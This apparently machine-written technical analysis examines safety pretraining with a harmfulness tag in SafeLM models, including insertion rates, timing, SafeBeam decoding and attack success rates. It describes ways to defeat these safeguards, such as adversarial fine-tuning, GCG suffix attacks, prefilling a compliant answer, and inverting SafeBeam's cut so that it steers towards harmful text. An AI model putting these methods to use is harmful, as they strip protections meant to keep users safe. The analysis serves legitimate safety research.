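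### Insertion rates of 3%, 5% and 10%

Maini and colleagues tried three insertion rates, each combined with the data interventions, and report that 5% gave the lowest ASR. They attribute this to "a balance between signal sparsity and training signal strength".

The paper reports no attack success rate (ASR) for any of the three rates in this comparison. Its ablations measure ASR after benign fine-tuning by default, and they give about 8% for tagged pretraining. That figure presumably belongs to the 5% rate, and there is no equivalent for 3% or 10%. The paper also doesn't report how many models were trained at each rate. With 600 billion tokens per model, it may well have been one, in which case a difference of a point or two could be chance. The comparison shows that 5% worked, but not how much worse the other rates were.

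The formula gives some idea of the benefits and drawbacks of a higher rate. The last two columns of the table are for an ideal model and a text whose words alone make a harmful label 99% likely.

| Insertion rate | Tags per 1,000 words | Highest possible tag probability | After 20 tag-free words | After 60 tag-free words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 | 3% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 50 | 5% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
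| 10% | 100 | 10% | 9.2% | 1.5% |

A 10% rate gives the strongest signal in short texts, but it also makes a missing tag much stronger evidence of safety, so the signal fades sooner. At 60 words, the 5% rate gives the strongest signal. This might partly explain why it did best, although a different text length would favour a different rate, and the explanation holds only if real models respond to missing tags.

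Two checkpoint names on Locus Lab's page suggest that the 5% and 10% models may also differ in which text carries tags, not just in how many tags it has. The names are identical except that one contains "metadata_5p" and the other "metadata45_10p". Both also contain "ref45", which fits refusals made from pages scored 4 and 5. If "45" means the same thing in "metadata45", the developers tagged only the most harmful pages for the 10% model, while the 5% model's name gives no such limit. It isn't certain that these are the models in the published comparison, or that "10p" is an insertion rate.

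### Original pages or rewritten ones

The data interventions replace harmful pages with generated text, so either the original pages went back into the training mixture with tags, or the tags went into the rewritten versions.

Most of the wording suggests that the tag is inserted into the original unsafe text rather than the rewrites. Maini and colleagues insert it into every segment "identified as unsafe through raw data safety scoring", and the input to their program is an "unsafe text segment". They rule out tags in safe content, and the rewrites are meant to be safe. They also present the method as an extension of earlier work that trained on harmful data with special tokens. In the abstract of the conference version, rephrasing and tagging are separate steps, and "unsafe content" receives the tag. Sam and colleagues likewise refer to unsafe data with metadata annotations.

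The descriptions of the training mixture, however, suggest that it did not include the original harmful pages, or at least do not mention them. Sam and colleagues list SafeWeb, RefuseWeb and Moral Education as their safety data, all of which consist of generated text. Among the study's limitations, they mention that some models saw more rewritten and refusal text than others, but not that some saw more harmful text, which would also be true if the mixture included tagged originals.

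The public release doesn't settle the question. No dataset name displayed on Locus Lab's page mentions tags or metadata, and neither the base model's card nor the instruction-tuned model's card mentions the tag. The training code would settle it, but the project site lists that code as forthcoming. The checkpoint name "all_raw_folders_meta" fits a model trained on raw pages with tags, while "score0_rephrased_from_beginning_meta" could describe tagged rewrites or rewrites mixed with tagged originals.

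The tags are more likely to be on the originals than on the rewrites, but this is unconfirmed. If only the originals carry them, the same subject appears in training both with tags, as in the Duluth postcard entry, and without them, as in the parent's explanation of lynching. The subject alone then doesn't determine whether a tag appears, so to predict the tag well the model has to attend to how a text treats its subject. If the rewrites carry the tags, the model learns to predict a tag in careful explanations for middle-school students, and a decoder that avoids the tag would steer away from the kind of text the team wanted the model to write.

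For models pretrained with the tag, Maini and colleagues also added "a small fraction (10%)" of tagged completions from WildGuardMix, a public collection of safety examples, during instruction tuning so that the models would keep interpreting the tag correctly. They don't specify whether the 10% refers to the whole instruction-tuning set or to WildGuardMix, or whether they inserted these tags with the same program as in pretraining. If they did, the tag probability in an assistant's answers should have the same 5% ceiling as in web text. If they used another rate or a fixed position, the ceiling could change after instruction tuning, and a threshold chosen on the base model would then no longer be suitable.

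## When in training to introduce the tag

Adding the tag only during instruction tuning would take far less compute than adding it during pretraining. Sam and colleagues pretrained each of their 1.7-billion-parameter models on 32 H100 processors for six to seven days, or about 5,000 processor-hours. A fine-tuning run used four processors for about four hours, or about 16 processor-hours. Adding the tag during pretraining is therefore worthwhile only if it makes models clearly safer than adding it during instruction tuning does.

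### Pretraining or fine-tuning only

Maini and colleagues compared the two options after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K. The attack success rate was about 8% for a model with the tag in pretraining, and about 30% for a model with standard pretraining and the tag added only in instruction tuning. They take this as confirmation that alignment is not unlearning.

The two models probably differed in more than the timing of the tag. Elsewhere in the paper, "standard pretraining" means training on raw web data, without the data interventions. The 8% figure, meanwhile, matches the team's result for the whole package, which combines the data interventions, the tag and SafeBeam (a decoding method that discards the candidate continuations with the highest tag probability). The paper's other results after benign fine-tuning show how much this could matter:

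| Pretraining data | No tag | Tag in instruction tuning only | Tag from pretraining onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web data | 38.8% | about 30% | not reported |
| With data interventions | 23.0% | not reported | about 8% |

The published comparison runs diagonally across this table and shows a gap of about 22 points. The data interventions could explain most of that gap, because they lower the ASR by almost 16 points without any tag. It is fairer to compare each tagged model with the untagged one in its own row. Measured this way, tagging in instruction tuning cut the ASR by about 9 points, or a quarter, and tagging from pretraining onwards cut it by about 15 points, or nearly two thirds. Starting in pretraining still has an advantage, but it is much smaller than the published gap. Even this comparison may be unfair, because Maini and colleagues don't state whether they used SafeBeam with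 the model tagged only in instruction tuning. If they didn't, part of the remaining difference comes from the decoder.

Either missing entry would help settle the question, and the team may already have the model for one of them. Locus Lab has released a checkpoint whose name contains "ift_gsm", "all_raw_folders_meta" and "metamix3p". The name fits a model pretrained on raw data with tags, instruction-tuned with some tagged examples, and then fine-tuned on GSM8K. Anyone could measure its ASR and compare it with the 30%.

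Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, ran a cleaner comparison with a different kind of label. They split each text into segments of around 100 words and put a label after each one, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. After each "Unsafe" label they also inserted the end-of-text token, so that the model would learn to stop there. They trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model with these labels in both pretraining and instruction tuning, and another with them only in instruction tuning. Neither model's pretraining included rewritten pages or refusal dialogues, so the difference between the models comes from the labels in pretraining.

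Both models stayed robust after benign fine-tuning and diverged only after adversarial fine-tuning, in which the attacker trains the model on harmful requests with harmful answers. The model that had learned the verdicts only in instruction tuning soon stopped producing them, while the model pretrained with verdicts kept producing them for longer. Pretraining with verdicts also raised the share of unsafe responses the model caught from 80% to 91%, although slightly more of its alarms were false.

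These results support Maini and colleagues' general view that labels learned in pretraining are more durable. They don't support the claim that labels learned in fine-tuning collapse after a little harmless training, since Li and colleagues found no real difference after that kind of training. However, Li and colleagues' set-up was an easier test, because they mixed about 30 examples from each model's own instruction-tuning data into the later fine-tuning data, which Maini and colleagues don't report doing.

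Model size may matter too. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Pretraining with verdicts gave better recognition of unsafe text at every size, but models given verdicts only in instruction tuning improved quickly as size increased. For a large model, adding verdicts only in instruction tuning takes less work and might be nearly as effective. Li and colleagues suggest labeling only a later part of the pretraining data as a compromise for such models.

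### Why instruction tuning needs tagged examples too

A model that learned the tag in pretraining can lose it during instruction tuning, so Maini and colleagues included the tagged WildGuardMix completions at that stage.

The training loss shows what would happen without those examples. Let $m$ be the tag probability at some position and $z$ the raw score that the model converts into that probability. A training step pushes $z$ in proportion to

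$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \begin{cases} 1-m & \text{if the next token is the tag} \\ -m & \text{if it is anything else.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the model gives the tag a probability of 5% in harmful text, and one position in 20 contains a tag. Each tag pushes the score up by 0.95, and the 19 other positions each push it down by 0.05, so the pushes cancel. If the tags disappear from the data, only the downward pushes remain. They are strongest where $m$ is highest, in text the model classifies as harmful.

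Safety examples for instruction tuning are full of harmful requests. If they were left untagged, the model would learn that the tag doesn't occur in conversations with users, especially those with harmful requests, where an operator most needs the warning. The model might still represent harmful and harmless text differently internally, but the tag probability would no longer reveal the difference.

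The same formula suggests that GSM8K is a mild test of the tag. The tag probability should already be close to zero in a school mathematics problem, so training on such problems hardly lowers it directly. Any damage would have to come indirectly, through changes to parameters that the model also uses for the tag. Training on untagged crime fiction or questions about drug overdoses would lower the tag probability much more, even if the user's purpose was harmless. Neither SafeLM paper reports a test with such fine-tuning data.

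Li and colleagues fine-tuned their model with and without two measures meant to preserve its verdicts. They mixed the 30 or so examples into the fine-tuning data, and they changed the prompt format at inference so that every reply began with a verdict. With both measures, the ASR was 0% after benign fine-tuning and 7% after adversarial fine-tuning. Without them, it rose to 20.75% and 79.5%. Pretraining on 100 billion tokens of labelled text was not enough on its own. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can apply both measures, but the developer of an open model such as SafeLM can't make users apply either.

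The 10% figure for tagged examples in SafeLM's instruction tuning is somewhat uncertain because the names of the tagged checkpoints contain "metamix3p". This could mean that 3% of the mixture was tagged, or it could refer to an insertion rate of 3% within the tagged examples.

### Starting at 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

If the tag belongs in pretraining, a developer still has to decide when to introduce it. Korbak and colleagues got better results from their small models the earlier in training they introduced labels. Sam and colleagues studied the question at SafeLM's scale in a January 2026 preprint, revised that February.

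The interventions joined the training mixture after 0%, 20% or 60% of the 600 billion tokens, while a fourth model, labelled 100%, trained only on safe data throughout. The 20% and 60% models also trained only on safe data until the interventions began. "Safe" probably means a safety score of 0, since a released checkpoint that appears to belong to this study has "score0_60p" in its name.

Sam and colleagues tested the models after pretraining, again after instruction tuning, and again after one pass through GSM8K. They generated answers with top-k sampling, which draws each token at random from the ten most likely ones, and separately with SafeBeam. They also attacked the instruction-tuned models with GCG, which searches for a string of tokens to add to a harmful request so that the model is likely to begin its answer with "Sure".

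| Test | Safest start with top-k sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | about 20% | 0% |
| Under the GCG attack | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

For ordinary harmful prompts, introducing the tag from the start of training was best at every stage with SafeBeam. With top-k sampling, a short delay was better. A start at 20% is among the best in all of the first three rows, while a start at 60% is no longer among the best after benign fine-tuning. The advantage of 20% over 0% looks small at that stage, because the safest start is roughly 20% according to the text but 0% or 20% according to the figure caption.

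In the earlier SafeLM work, Maini and colleagues measured an ASR after benign fine-tuning of 43.8% for a model trained only on safe data, 23.0% for one with the data interventions from the start, and 8.3% for the full package with SafeBeam. If the 2026 models behave similarly, starting the interventions at some point would lower ASR by around 20 points compared with never starting them, and starting at 0% rather than 20% of training would make much less difference.

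The GCG result breaks the pattern. With SafeBeam, models that began with a safe-only phase resisted the attack significantly better than the model with interventions from the start. Sam and colleagues call this surprising and offer no explanation. A developer who plans to use SafeBeam therefore can't assume that the earliest start is the safest against every threat.

The preprint's summary changed between versions. The January abstract favoured early starts in general, and the discussion of base models stated that earlier interventions "consistently" improve safety, then reported that starts at 20% and 60% did best. The February abstract instead recommends starting at 20% to 60% for top-k sampling and immediately for decoding that uses the tag. This fits the results better, but the abstract still overstates the case for 60% by adding that the benefits of a delay are clearest after benign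 fine-tuning.

### Whether the top-k results involve the tag at all

Sam and colleagues describe two sets of models, one trained with all the interventions, including the tag, and one with only rephrasing and refusals. The SafeBeam results must come from models trained with the tag, because SafeBeam needs it, but the paper doesn't specify which set produced the top-k results.

The top-k results more likely come from the untagged set. Sam and colleagues mention decoding changes only for the tagged set, which suggests that they decoded the other in the ordinary way. When they summarize their safety results, they refer to "metadata-annotated unsafe data" for SafeBeam and only to "safety pretraining interventions" for top-k sampling. They also follow the evaluation settings of the SafeLM paper, where the result without SafeBeam, 23.0%, is the same as the result for the data interventions alone.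 However, they introduce top-k sampling and SafeBeam as two choices at deployment, which would more naturally describe one model decoded in two ways.

If the top-k results come from untagged models, they show when to introduce rewritten pages and refusals, but not when to introduce the tag. The two columns of the table would then describe different models, so they would not conflict. A developer could test the most promising combination, which starts the data interventions at 20% and the tag at 0%, but tagging from the start would require including some harmful text in what is now the safe-only phase.

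### Early tags and the model's internal representations

The clearest evidence on the tag itself comes from linear probes. A probe is a simple classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text. If a probe can distinguish harmful from harmless text, the model must represent the difference in a fairly accessible form. Sam and colleagues trained each probe on the last-token activations from 500 safe and 500 unsafe web texts, and plotted tagged and untagged models separately.

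They measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe rates a random harmful text as more harmful than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the final layer, models trained with tags from the start had the highest AUC. Starting interventions earlier also raised AUC slightly in untagged models.

Sam and colleagues overstate this result by calling it a much cleaner separation. Judging roughly from the axes of their figures, all final-layer values lie between 0.785 and 0.815 for the base models and between 0.79 and 0.825 for the instruction-tuned models. The best and worst base models differ by at most three percentage points. Even a model that never saw a tag, a refusal or a rewritten page ranks a random pair correctly nearly four times in five. Tagging from the start improves on this slightly, in the direction Maini and colleagues predicted.

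A linear probe also differs from SafeBeam in that it compares unrelated web pages, while SafeBeam relies on differences in tag probability between possible continuations of the same text. Better probe results are consistent with better steering, as Sam and colleagues point out, but they don't show that one causes the other.

### Earlier tags or more tags

Sam and colleagues suggest that safety training may be superficial and easy for later fine-tuning to remove if it starts too late, but may interfere with learning basic language if it starts too early. They compare delaying safety training to human education, in which children learn language and arithmetic before they learn about wars.

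Their capability tests don't support the worry about language. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2% when interventions started at 0% of training, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60%, and 36.1% with safe data only. The largest difference was on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where the model scored 12.7% with interventions from the start and 5.8% with interventions from 60%. Starting early evidently taught the model more facts, perhaps because the rewritten pages preserve material that the safe-only data lacks.

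The whole experiment confounds start time with the amount of intervention data, because an earlier start also means more of that data. The training mixture included interventions for 600 billion tokens when they started at 0% of training, 480 billion at 20% and 240 billion at 60%. SafeBeam may work best with a start at 0% only because that model saw the most tags, and the probe results are confounded in the same way.

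With top-k sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% were safer before benign fine-tuning even though they saw less intervention data. The quantity of data therefore can't explain their advantage, but chance might. The error bands for top-k sampling cover five random seeds, which most likely means five rounds of sampling from the same model. Each model took 5,000 processor-hours to train, so Sam and colleagues probably trained each one only once. Two training runs with identical settings can also differ, and the error bands probably don't include that variation.

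*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports an experiment on timing that keeps the amount of data equal. The researchers inserted short first-person comments, written by another AI model to reflect a list of values called a constitution, into about 10% of their pretraining documents. One model trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and a second trained on the same comments only in the final stage. The researchers arranged the loss so that both models learned from the same set of tokens.

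The early comments had a large effect on the values of models with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. The model that saw the comments from the start did 19 points better at avoiding the risky option in moral dilemmas unlike anything in training, and 14 points better on the harder questions about its constitution. The gaps were only about 4 and 7 points for models with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, so experiments on models of SafeLM's size may understate the effect of early training.

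Seeing the comments early did not improve resistance to harmful requests. At both sizes, the model that saw them only at the end was as robust as the other or slightly more so. This outcome is the closest to what ASR measures for SafeLM, and it suggests that a late start could be enough to make a model resist harmful requests. But the comments are much richer than a harmfulness tag, and nobody used them to steer decoding, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit of early tags for SafeBeam.

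The same researchers then trained their finished models on 60,000 harmless examples of chemistry teaching. The ASR on direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and starting the comments at the beginning of pretraining gave no clear protection. When they mixed in 3,000 of the original safety examples, the ASR returned to about 2% for every model, including those that had seen no comments in pretraining. For a developer who controls the later fine-tuning, mixing in a few safety examples may protect against harmful requests better than any choice of when to start the comments.

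## Steering generation away from the tag

The tag probability affects a model's answers only if the software that generates the text uses it. Maini and colleagues designed Safe Beam Search (SafeBeam) to do this by adapting beam search, a standard method. At each step, SafeBeam discards the half of the candidate continuations with the highest tag probability.

### Ordinary beam search

The simplest way to generate text is to add the most likely next token and repeat. The result can be poor, because a likely token may have only unlikely continuations. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial texts, called beams. At each step it extends every beam with likely next tokens, scores the longer texts and keeps the best $k$.

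The score is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens generated so far. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 have a score of $\log 0.5 + \log 0.4 = -1.61$. A score closer to zero means the text is more likely, and each new token lowers the score.

Beam search can still miss the most likely text, since it may drop a beam that would have led to it. The search isn't random, so the same prompt always produces the same answer, whereas top-k sampling can produce a different one each time.

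### SafeBeam step by step

In the pseudocode that Maini and colleagues print, $f(t \mid y)$ is the probability the model gives to token $t$ after text $y$, $s(y)$ is the score of $y$, and $\tau$ is the harmfulness tag. SafeBeam works as follows:

1. Start with a single beam, the prompt, with a score of 0.
2. Extend each beam $y$ with its $N$ most likely next tokens. Each token $t$ gives a candidate $y'$, which is $y$ followed by $t$, with the score $s(y') = s(y) + \log f(t \mid y)$.
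3. Run the model on each candidate and read $f(\tau \mid y')$, the probability that the tag comes next.
4. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probability.
5. From the rest, keep the $k$ candidates with the highest scores. These are the new beams.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 up to the length limit, then return the beam with the highest score.

Steps 3 and 4 are the only additions to ordinary beam search. Step 4 uses the tag probability to discard candidates, but that probability isn't part of the score, so it doesn't affect which of the remaining candidates become beams. In their introduction, Maini and colleagues describe SafeBeam as choosing the next token to minimise the tag probability, which is not quite what the pseudocode does.

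Sam and colleagues report using 10 beams, generating answers of up to 256 tokens, and discarding half of the candidates. They say they follow the earlier paper exactly, so the 2025 results probably used the same settings. Neither paper gives $N$. It must be at least 2, because otherwise fewer than $k$ candidates would remain after the cut. If it is exactly 2, exactly $k$ candidates remain, so there is no selection left to make in step 5.

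### One step with two beams

Suppose the prompt is "The neighbours were noisy again last night, so", and SafeBeam runs with $k = 2$ and $N = 3$. After a few steps, the two beams are "I went over and" (score −2.0) and "I told them they" (score −2.4). The invented numbers below show the next step.

| Candidate | Log-probability of the new word | Score | Tag probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
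| I went over and **smashed** | −0.9 | −2.9 | 3.8% | Discarded by the cut |
| I went over and **asked** | −1.3 | −3.3 | 0.4% | Kept |
| I went over and **yelled** | −1.6 | −3.6 | 1.6% | Kept |
| I told them they **deserved** | −0.8 | −3.2 | 3.1% | Discarded by the cut |
| I told them they **should** | −1.3 | −3.7 | 0.9% | Dropped on score |
| I told them they **were** | −1.9 | −4.3 | 2.2% | Discarded by the cut |

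Ordinary beam search would keep "smashed" and "deserved", the two candidates with the highest scores. SafeBeam discards both, along with "were". Of the three that remain, "asked" and "yelled" have the highest scores and become the new beams. "Yelled" is chosen over "should", despite having a higher tag probability, because SafeBeam ranks the remaining candidates only by score.

SafeBeam looks only one token ahead, but the tag probability is partly a forecast, so it can reflect harm that would come later in the text. For example, the word "deserved" is harmless, but it can have a high tag probability if texts that continue this way often become harmful.

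### Avoiding harmful text or asking for good text

Maini and colleagues write in their conference abstract that they use the harmfulness tag to steer models "away from unsafe generations". Earlier methods put a "safe" tag in the prompt, but SafeLM has no such tag, and SafeBeam adds nothing to the prompt.

Korbak and colleagues put a "good" token in front of the text they wanted generated. Their models had learned to write "good" and "bad" tokens as well as to read them, so the team had to keep these out of the output. For the toxicity and personal information tasks, they set the probability of both tokens to zero during generation. For computer code, they blocked only the "bad" token, let the model write "good" before each new line, and removed the "good" tokens afterwards.

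Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence changes a probability, shows what the "good" token does. Let $c$ be the text so far, $w$ a possible next token and $S$ the event that the text is safe. Then

$$P(w \mid c, S) = \frac{P(S \mid c, w)}{P(S \mid c)}\,P(w \mid c).$$

The denominator is the same for every $w$, so conditioning on safe text scales each token's ordinary probability in proportion to the chance that the text is safe if that token comes next. A risky token becomes less likely but stays possible. The conditional model learns the left-hand side directly, so generating text requires no separate calculation.

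In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a small classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished text would have a desired property, and multiplied its output by the language model's probabilities. In one experiment, the model had to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with the right metre and rhyme, and finish a sentence at the end of the couplet. With the classifier, it succeeded 44% of the time, while a fine-tuned model succeeded 21% of the time and the original model never did. The experiment did not test safety, but it shows that a prediction about the whole text can strongly steer generation, one token at a time.

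The harmfulness tag could do the same job. Since an ideal model's tag probability divided by 0.05 is the chance of a harmful label, the chance that the text is safe is

$$P(S \mid c, w) = 1 - \frac{P(\tau \mid c, w)}{0.05}.$$

Beam search could add the logarithm of this weight to each candidate's score when ranking candidates, instead of discarding half of them. In the example, the ranking would change:

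| New word | Original score | Weight | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| asked | −3.3 | 0.92 | −3.4 |
| should | −3.7 | 0.82 | −3.9 |
| yelled | −3.6 | 0.68 | −4.0 |
| deserved | −3.2 | 0.38 | −4.2 |
| smashed | −2.9 | 0.24 | −4.3 |
| were | −4.3 | 0.56 | −4.9 |

The two beams would now be "asked" and "should". "Yelled" is dropped because its higher tag probability still counts against it, whereas SafeBeam ignores tag probabilities once a candidate has passed the cut. "Smashed" falls from first place to fifth but could still be kept if the alternatives were much less likely.

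Maini and colleagues mention "monitoring or penalizing" the tag's likelihood as ways to steer the model, but they specify only the hard cut. Neither SafeLM paper compares it with a soft penalty. The hard cut's advantage is that it removes even a very likely harmful candidate, provided enough other candidates have a lower tag probability. A soft penalty better distinguishes slightly risky candidates from very risky ones, but it depends on well-calibrated tag probabilities. If instruction tuning raised the ceiling above 5%, for instance, some weights would be negative.

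### The extra computation

One run of the model gives the probabilities of every possible next token. Sampling therefore needs one run per token, and ordinary beam search needs $k$. SafeBeam needs $kN$ runs per step, one to get the tag probability of each candidate. Those runs also give the next-token probabilities needed to extend the surviving beams, so an efficient program can reuse them at the next step. Without this reuse, each step needs $k(N+1)$ runs.

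| Method | Runs per token | Runs for 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 1 | 256 |
| Beam search, $k = 10$ | 10 | 2,560 |
| SafeBeam, $k = 10$, $N = 2$ | 20 | 5,120 |
| SafeBeam, $k = 10$, $N = 10$ | 100 | 25,600 |

The figures are approximate because the first step has only one beam. They also overstate the difference in waiting time, since a graphics processor can run many candidates in parallel. Still, Maini and colleagues call the filter "lightweight", which is true only for a small $N$. The pseudocode clearly applies the cut to the extended candidates, although Sam and colleagues describe it as discarding half of the "beams", which could mean half of the ten existing beams, before they are extended. Cutting the existing beams would add almost no computation, because ordinary beam search already computes the tag's probability after each beam.

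Other methods have had the same problem. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, point out that if a classifier has to read every candidate, computation grows in proportion to the number of candidates. They avoided this with a smaller language model trained on both desired and undesired text. They ran it once for each kind and compared the two sets of predictions, which let them classify every possible next token at once. This increased generation time from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds per token.

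A model trained with the harmfulness tag could in principle use the same shortcut on itself. Run it once on the text so far, $c$, and once on $c$ followed by the tag. The second run shows which words the model expects in harmful text. For an ideal model with insertion rate $p$, Bayes' rule then gives the tag probability after any next word $w$:

$$P(\tau \mid c, w) = (1-p)\,P(\tau \mid c)\,\frac{P(w \mid c, \tau)}{P(w \mid c)}.$$

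If the tag probability is 2%, and $w$ is twice as likely after a tag as without one, the tag probability after $w$ will be about 3.9%. This calculation takes $2k$ runs per step, regardless of $N$. The SafeLM papers don't test this method, and it would work only if the model had learned to predict accurately both with and without the tag.

### Problems with discarding exactly half

Neither SafeLM paper discusses how SafeBeam might fail or measures how often the weaknesses described here matter. These weaknesses follow from SafeBeam's pseudocode and from how an ideal model would predict the tag.

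SafeBeam always discards half of the candidates, even if all of them are harmless. Suppose a user asks for a soup recipe and every beam has reached "chop the onions with a sharp". "Knife" is by far the most likely next word, but it may also have a slightly higher tag probability than the alternatives, perhaps 0.03% instead of 0.01%. With ten beams and ten candidates from each, SafeBeam discards 50 of the 100 candidates, which could include all ten that end in "knife". The recipe would then have to continue with a less suitable word.

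Krause and colleagues' filter avoids this problem by using a fixed threshold. It keeps every token that is likely enough to lead to the desired kind of text, so it can leave harmless text unchanged. SafeBeam could likewise discard only candidates with a tag probability above, for example, 1%, which in an ideal model means a 20% chance of a harmful label.

SafeBeam keeps half of the candidates even when all of them are harmful. For example, if a user asks for a threatening letter and the tag probabilities all lie between 4.7% and 4.9%, SafeBeam removes the half with the highest probabilities and continues generating. The differences are small because all the candidates are close to the 5% ceiling, so random errors in the model's predictions may determine which ones remain.

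SafeBeam can produce a refusal only if one is among the candidates. One may well be there at the start of an answer, since an instruction-tuned model often gives some probability to "I can't help with that". Once every beam begins with "Sure, here is the letter", a refusal is unlikely to be among the next $N$ tokens of any beam. An attacker who can write the first words of the answer could therefore remove SafeBeam's best opportunity to steer.

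A relative cut has one advantage over a fixed threshold. For an ideal model, missing tags are evidence of safety, so its tag probability falls as an answer grows, and a fixed threshold might stop working. But the candidates at each step are about the same length and contain equally few tags, so the missing tags lower their tag probabilities without changing their order, and SafeBeam would still discard the half with the higher probabilities.

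### Candidates that only look safe

The pseudocode allows the tag itself to be one of the $N$ next tokens. In clearly harmful text, the tag has a probability of up to 5%, which could easily put it among the ten most likely tokens. Since the ideal tag probability drops to zero right after a tag, a candidate that ends in the tag normally survives the cut, even though the model has just marked the text as harmful.

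If this candidate also has a high enough score, it becomes a beam. Its tag probability then rises to 5% at the next word and stays there, so later cuts will probably remove it if other beams are safer. If all the beams contain a tag, an ideal model gives every continuation the same tag probability, so the cut becomes arbitrary. The tags may also make the continuations more harmful.

A simple solution is to set the tag's probability to zero when extending the beams, as Korbak and colleagues did with their "bad" token, but still use its original probability in the look-ahead step.

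The end-of-text token probably causes a similar problem. Developers usually join training texts with this token between them, and the insertion program never puts a tag before the first word of a text. The ideal tag probability after an end-of-text token is therefore zero too, so a candidate that ends the answer looks safe even if the answer is harmful. This may make SafeBeam more likely to stop early.

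If SafeLM's developers inserted tags only between words, unfinished words can also pass the cut too easily, because the model has to estimate whether a word is complete before it can predict a tag. If $h$ is the chance of a harmful label and $e$ the chance that the current word is complete, the ideal tag probability is

$$P(\tau \mid c) = p\,h\,e.$$

Two candidates can each have a 90% chance of a harmful label but different tag probabilities. If one ends in a word that is certainly complete, its tag probability is 4.5%. If the other ends in a fragment with only a 10% chance of being a complete word, its tag probability is 0.45%, so it looks ten times safer. The risk is greatest for rare words, including many drug and chemical names, because models usually split them into several tokens. The cut can still remove such a candidate once the word is complete, but the safer beams may already have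 been discarded.

The decoder could correct for this by dividing the tag probability by $e$. It can estimate $e$ by adding the probabilities of the tag and of all tokens that begin a new word, which are already available from the same forward pass.

### Stopping at the tag

Another option is to treat the tag as a stop signal. Sam and colleagues use the category "shortcircuit" for SafeBeam answers that end because the model produced the tag. They suggest that a service could replace such an answer with a standard refusal. This works even when every candidate is harmful, because the refusal doesn't have to come from the model.

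The category also suggests that SafeBeam sometimes lets the tag through, as its pseudocode would allow. How often this ends an answer may depend on how the program scores beams of different lengths, which neither paper explains. Each token lowers a beam's score, so without an adjustment for length, a single beam that stops at a tag could outscore nine complete answers. At an average of −0.5 per token, a full answer of 256 tokens scores −128, but a beam that stops at a tag after 20 tokens might score only about −13. This would be welcome when the request is harmful, but a stray tag would also cause a harmless request to be refused.

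Stopping at the tag also works with ordinary sampling and needs no extra computation, but it is slow and unreliable. Even in text that is certainly harmful, there is a 36% chance of getting through 20 positions without a tag, and a user who sees the answer as it appears could read much of it before it stops. In harmless text, small errors add up. If a real model gives the tag a probability of 0.1% at every position in a harmless 200-token answer, it will stop 18% of such answers.

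Xhonneux and colleagues describe two ways to adjust this trade-off for their red flag token. One is to add a constant to the token's raw score before the model converts its scores into probabilities, so that the flag appears more often. For the harmfulness tag, adding 3 would raise a probability of 5% to 51%, which would stop harmful answers almost at once. But it would also raise a probability of 0.1% to 2%, which would stop 98% of harmless 200-token answers.

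The other method, an alarm threshold like the one Xhonneux and colleagues chose, suits SafeLM better. A 2% threshold is well above 0.1% and well below 5%, so it separates the two cases without relying on a random draw. It adds no computation, because the model already calculates the tag's probability at every step. However, the operator would have to test the threshold on long answers, where the tag's probability may have fallen.

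An operator could combine the two methods by using SafeBeam when at least one candidate has a low tag probability and returning a fixed refusal when none do. The SafeLM papers don't test this combination.

### Steering depends on who runs the model

SafeBeam is part of the software that runs the model, not part of the model's parameters. Someone who downloads a tagged model and generates text by ordinary sampling therefore gets whatever safety its training provides, but not the steering.

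This is also the default for the public release. The model card for Locus Lab's instruction-tuned model gives loading instructions that use a standard software library, and Maini and colleagues' project site listed no decoder in October 2025. Anyone who wants to use SafeBeam would probably have to implement it from the pseudocode, choose a value for $N$, and apply it to one of the research checkpoints that seem to include the tag.

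A company that runs the model on its own servers can run every answer through SafeBeam. Users of an open model can change one line of code so that SafeBeam discards the half of the candidates with the lowest tag probability, which would steer the model towards harmful text.

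## Measuring harmful completions, attack success and the costs

Maini and colleagues compared three set-ups: a standard model pretrained on raw web data, a safety-pretrained model with ordinary decoding, and a safety-pretrained model with SafeBeam. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) of each after pretraining, after instruction tuning, and after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K. These nine figures are the main evidence that SafeLM is safer than an ordinary model of the same size.

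### The test at each stage

Direct requests are a poor test of a base model because it only continues text. The team therefore took existing sets of harmful requests and rewrote them as the beginnings of texts. As an invented example, "Explain how to get into a neighbour's house without a key" might become "To get into a neighbour's house without a key, start by". The model fails if it continues with usable instructions. The jb-completions dataset contains 990 such prompts.

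For the second stage, the team instruction-tuned every model on UltraChat-200k, a collection of ordinary conversations, and on two safety collections, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. Refusal examples made up about a tenth of the data. The model with standard pretraining also received this safety training, so SafeLM is compared with a normally aligned model. The test prompts at this stage are direct requests from four public collections: HarmBench, JailbreakBench, AdvBench and TDC, named after the Trojan Detection Challenge competition.

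For the third stage, the team fine-tuned the models on GSM8K and then put the same harmful requests to them again.

### The nine results

| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

The safety ranking is the same at every stage, with standard pretraining the least safe and SafeBeam the safest. This ranking alone does not show how much of the difference comes from the tag.

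The gaps between the base models are too large to come from the choice of prompts. An ASR of $a$, measured on $n$ prompts, has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

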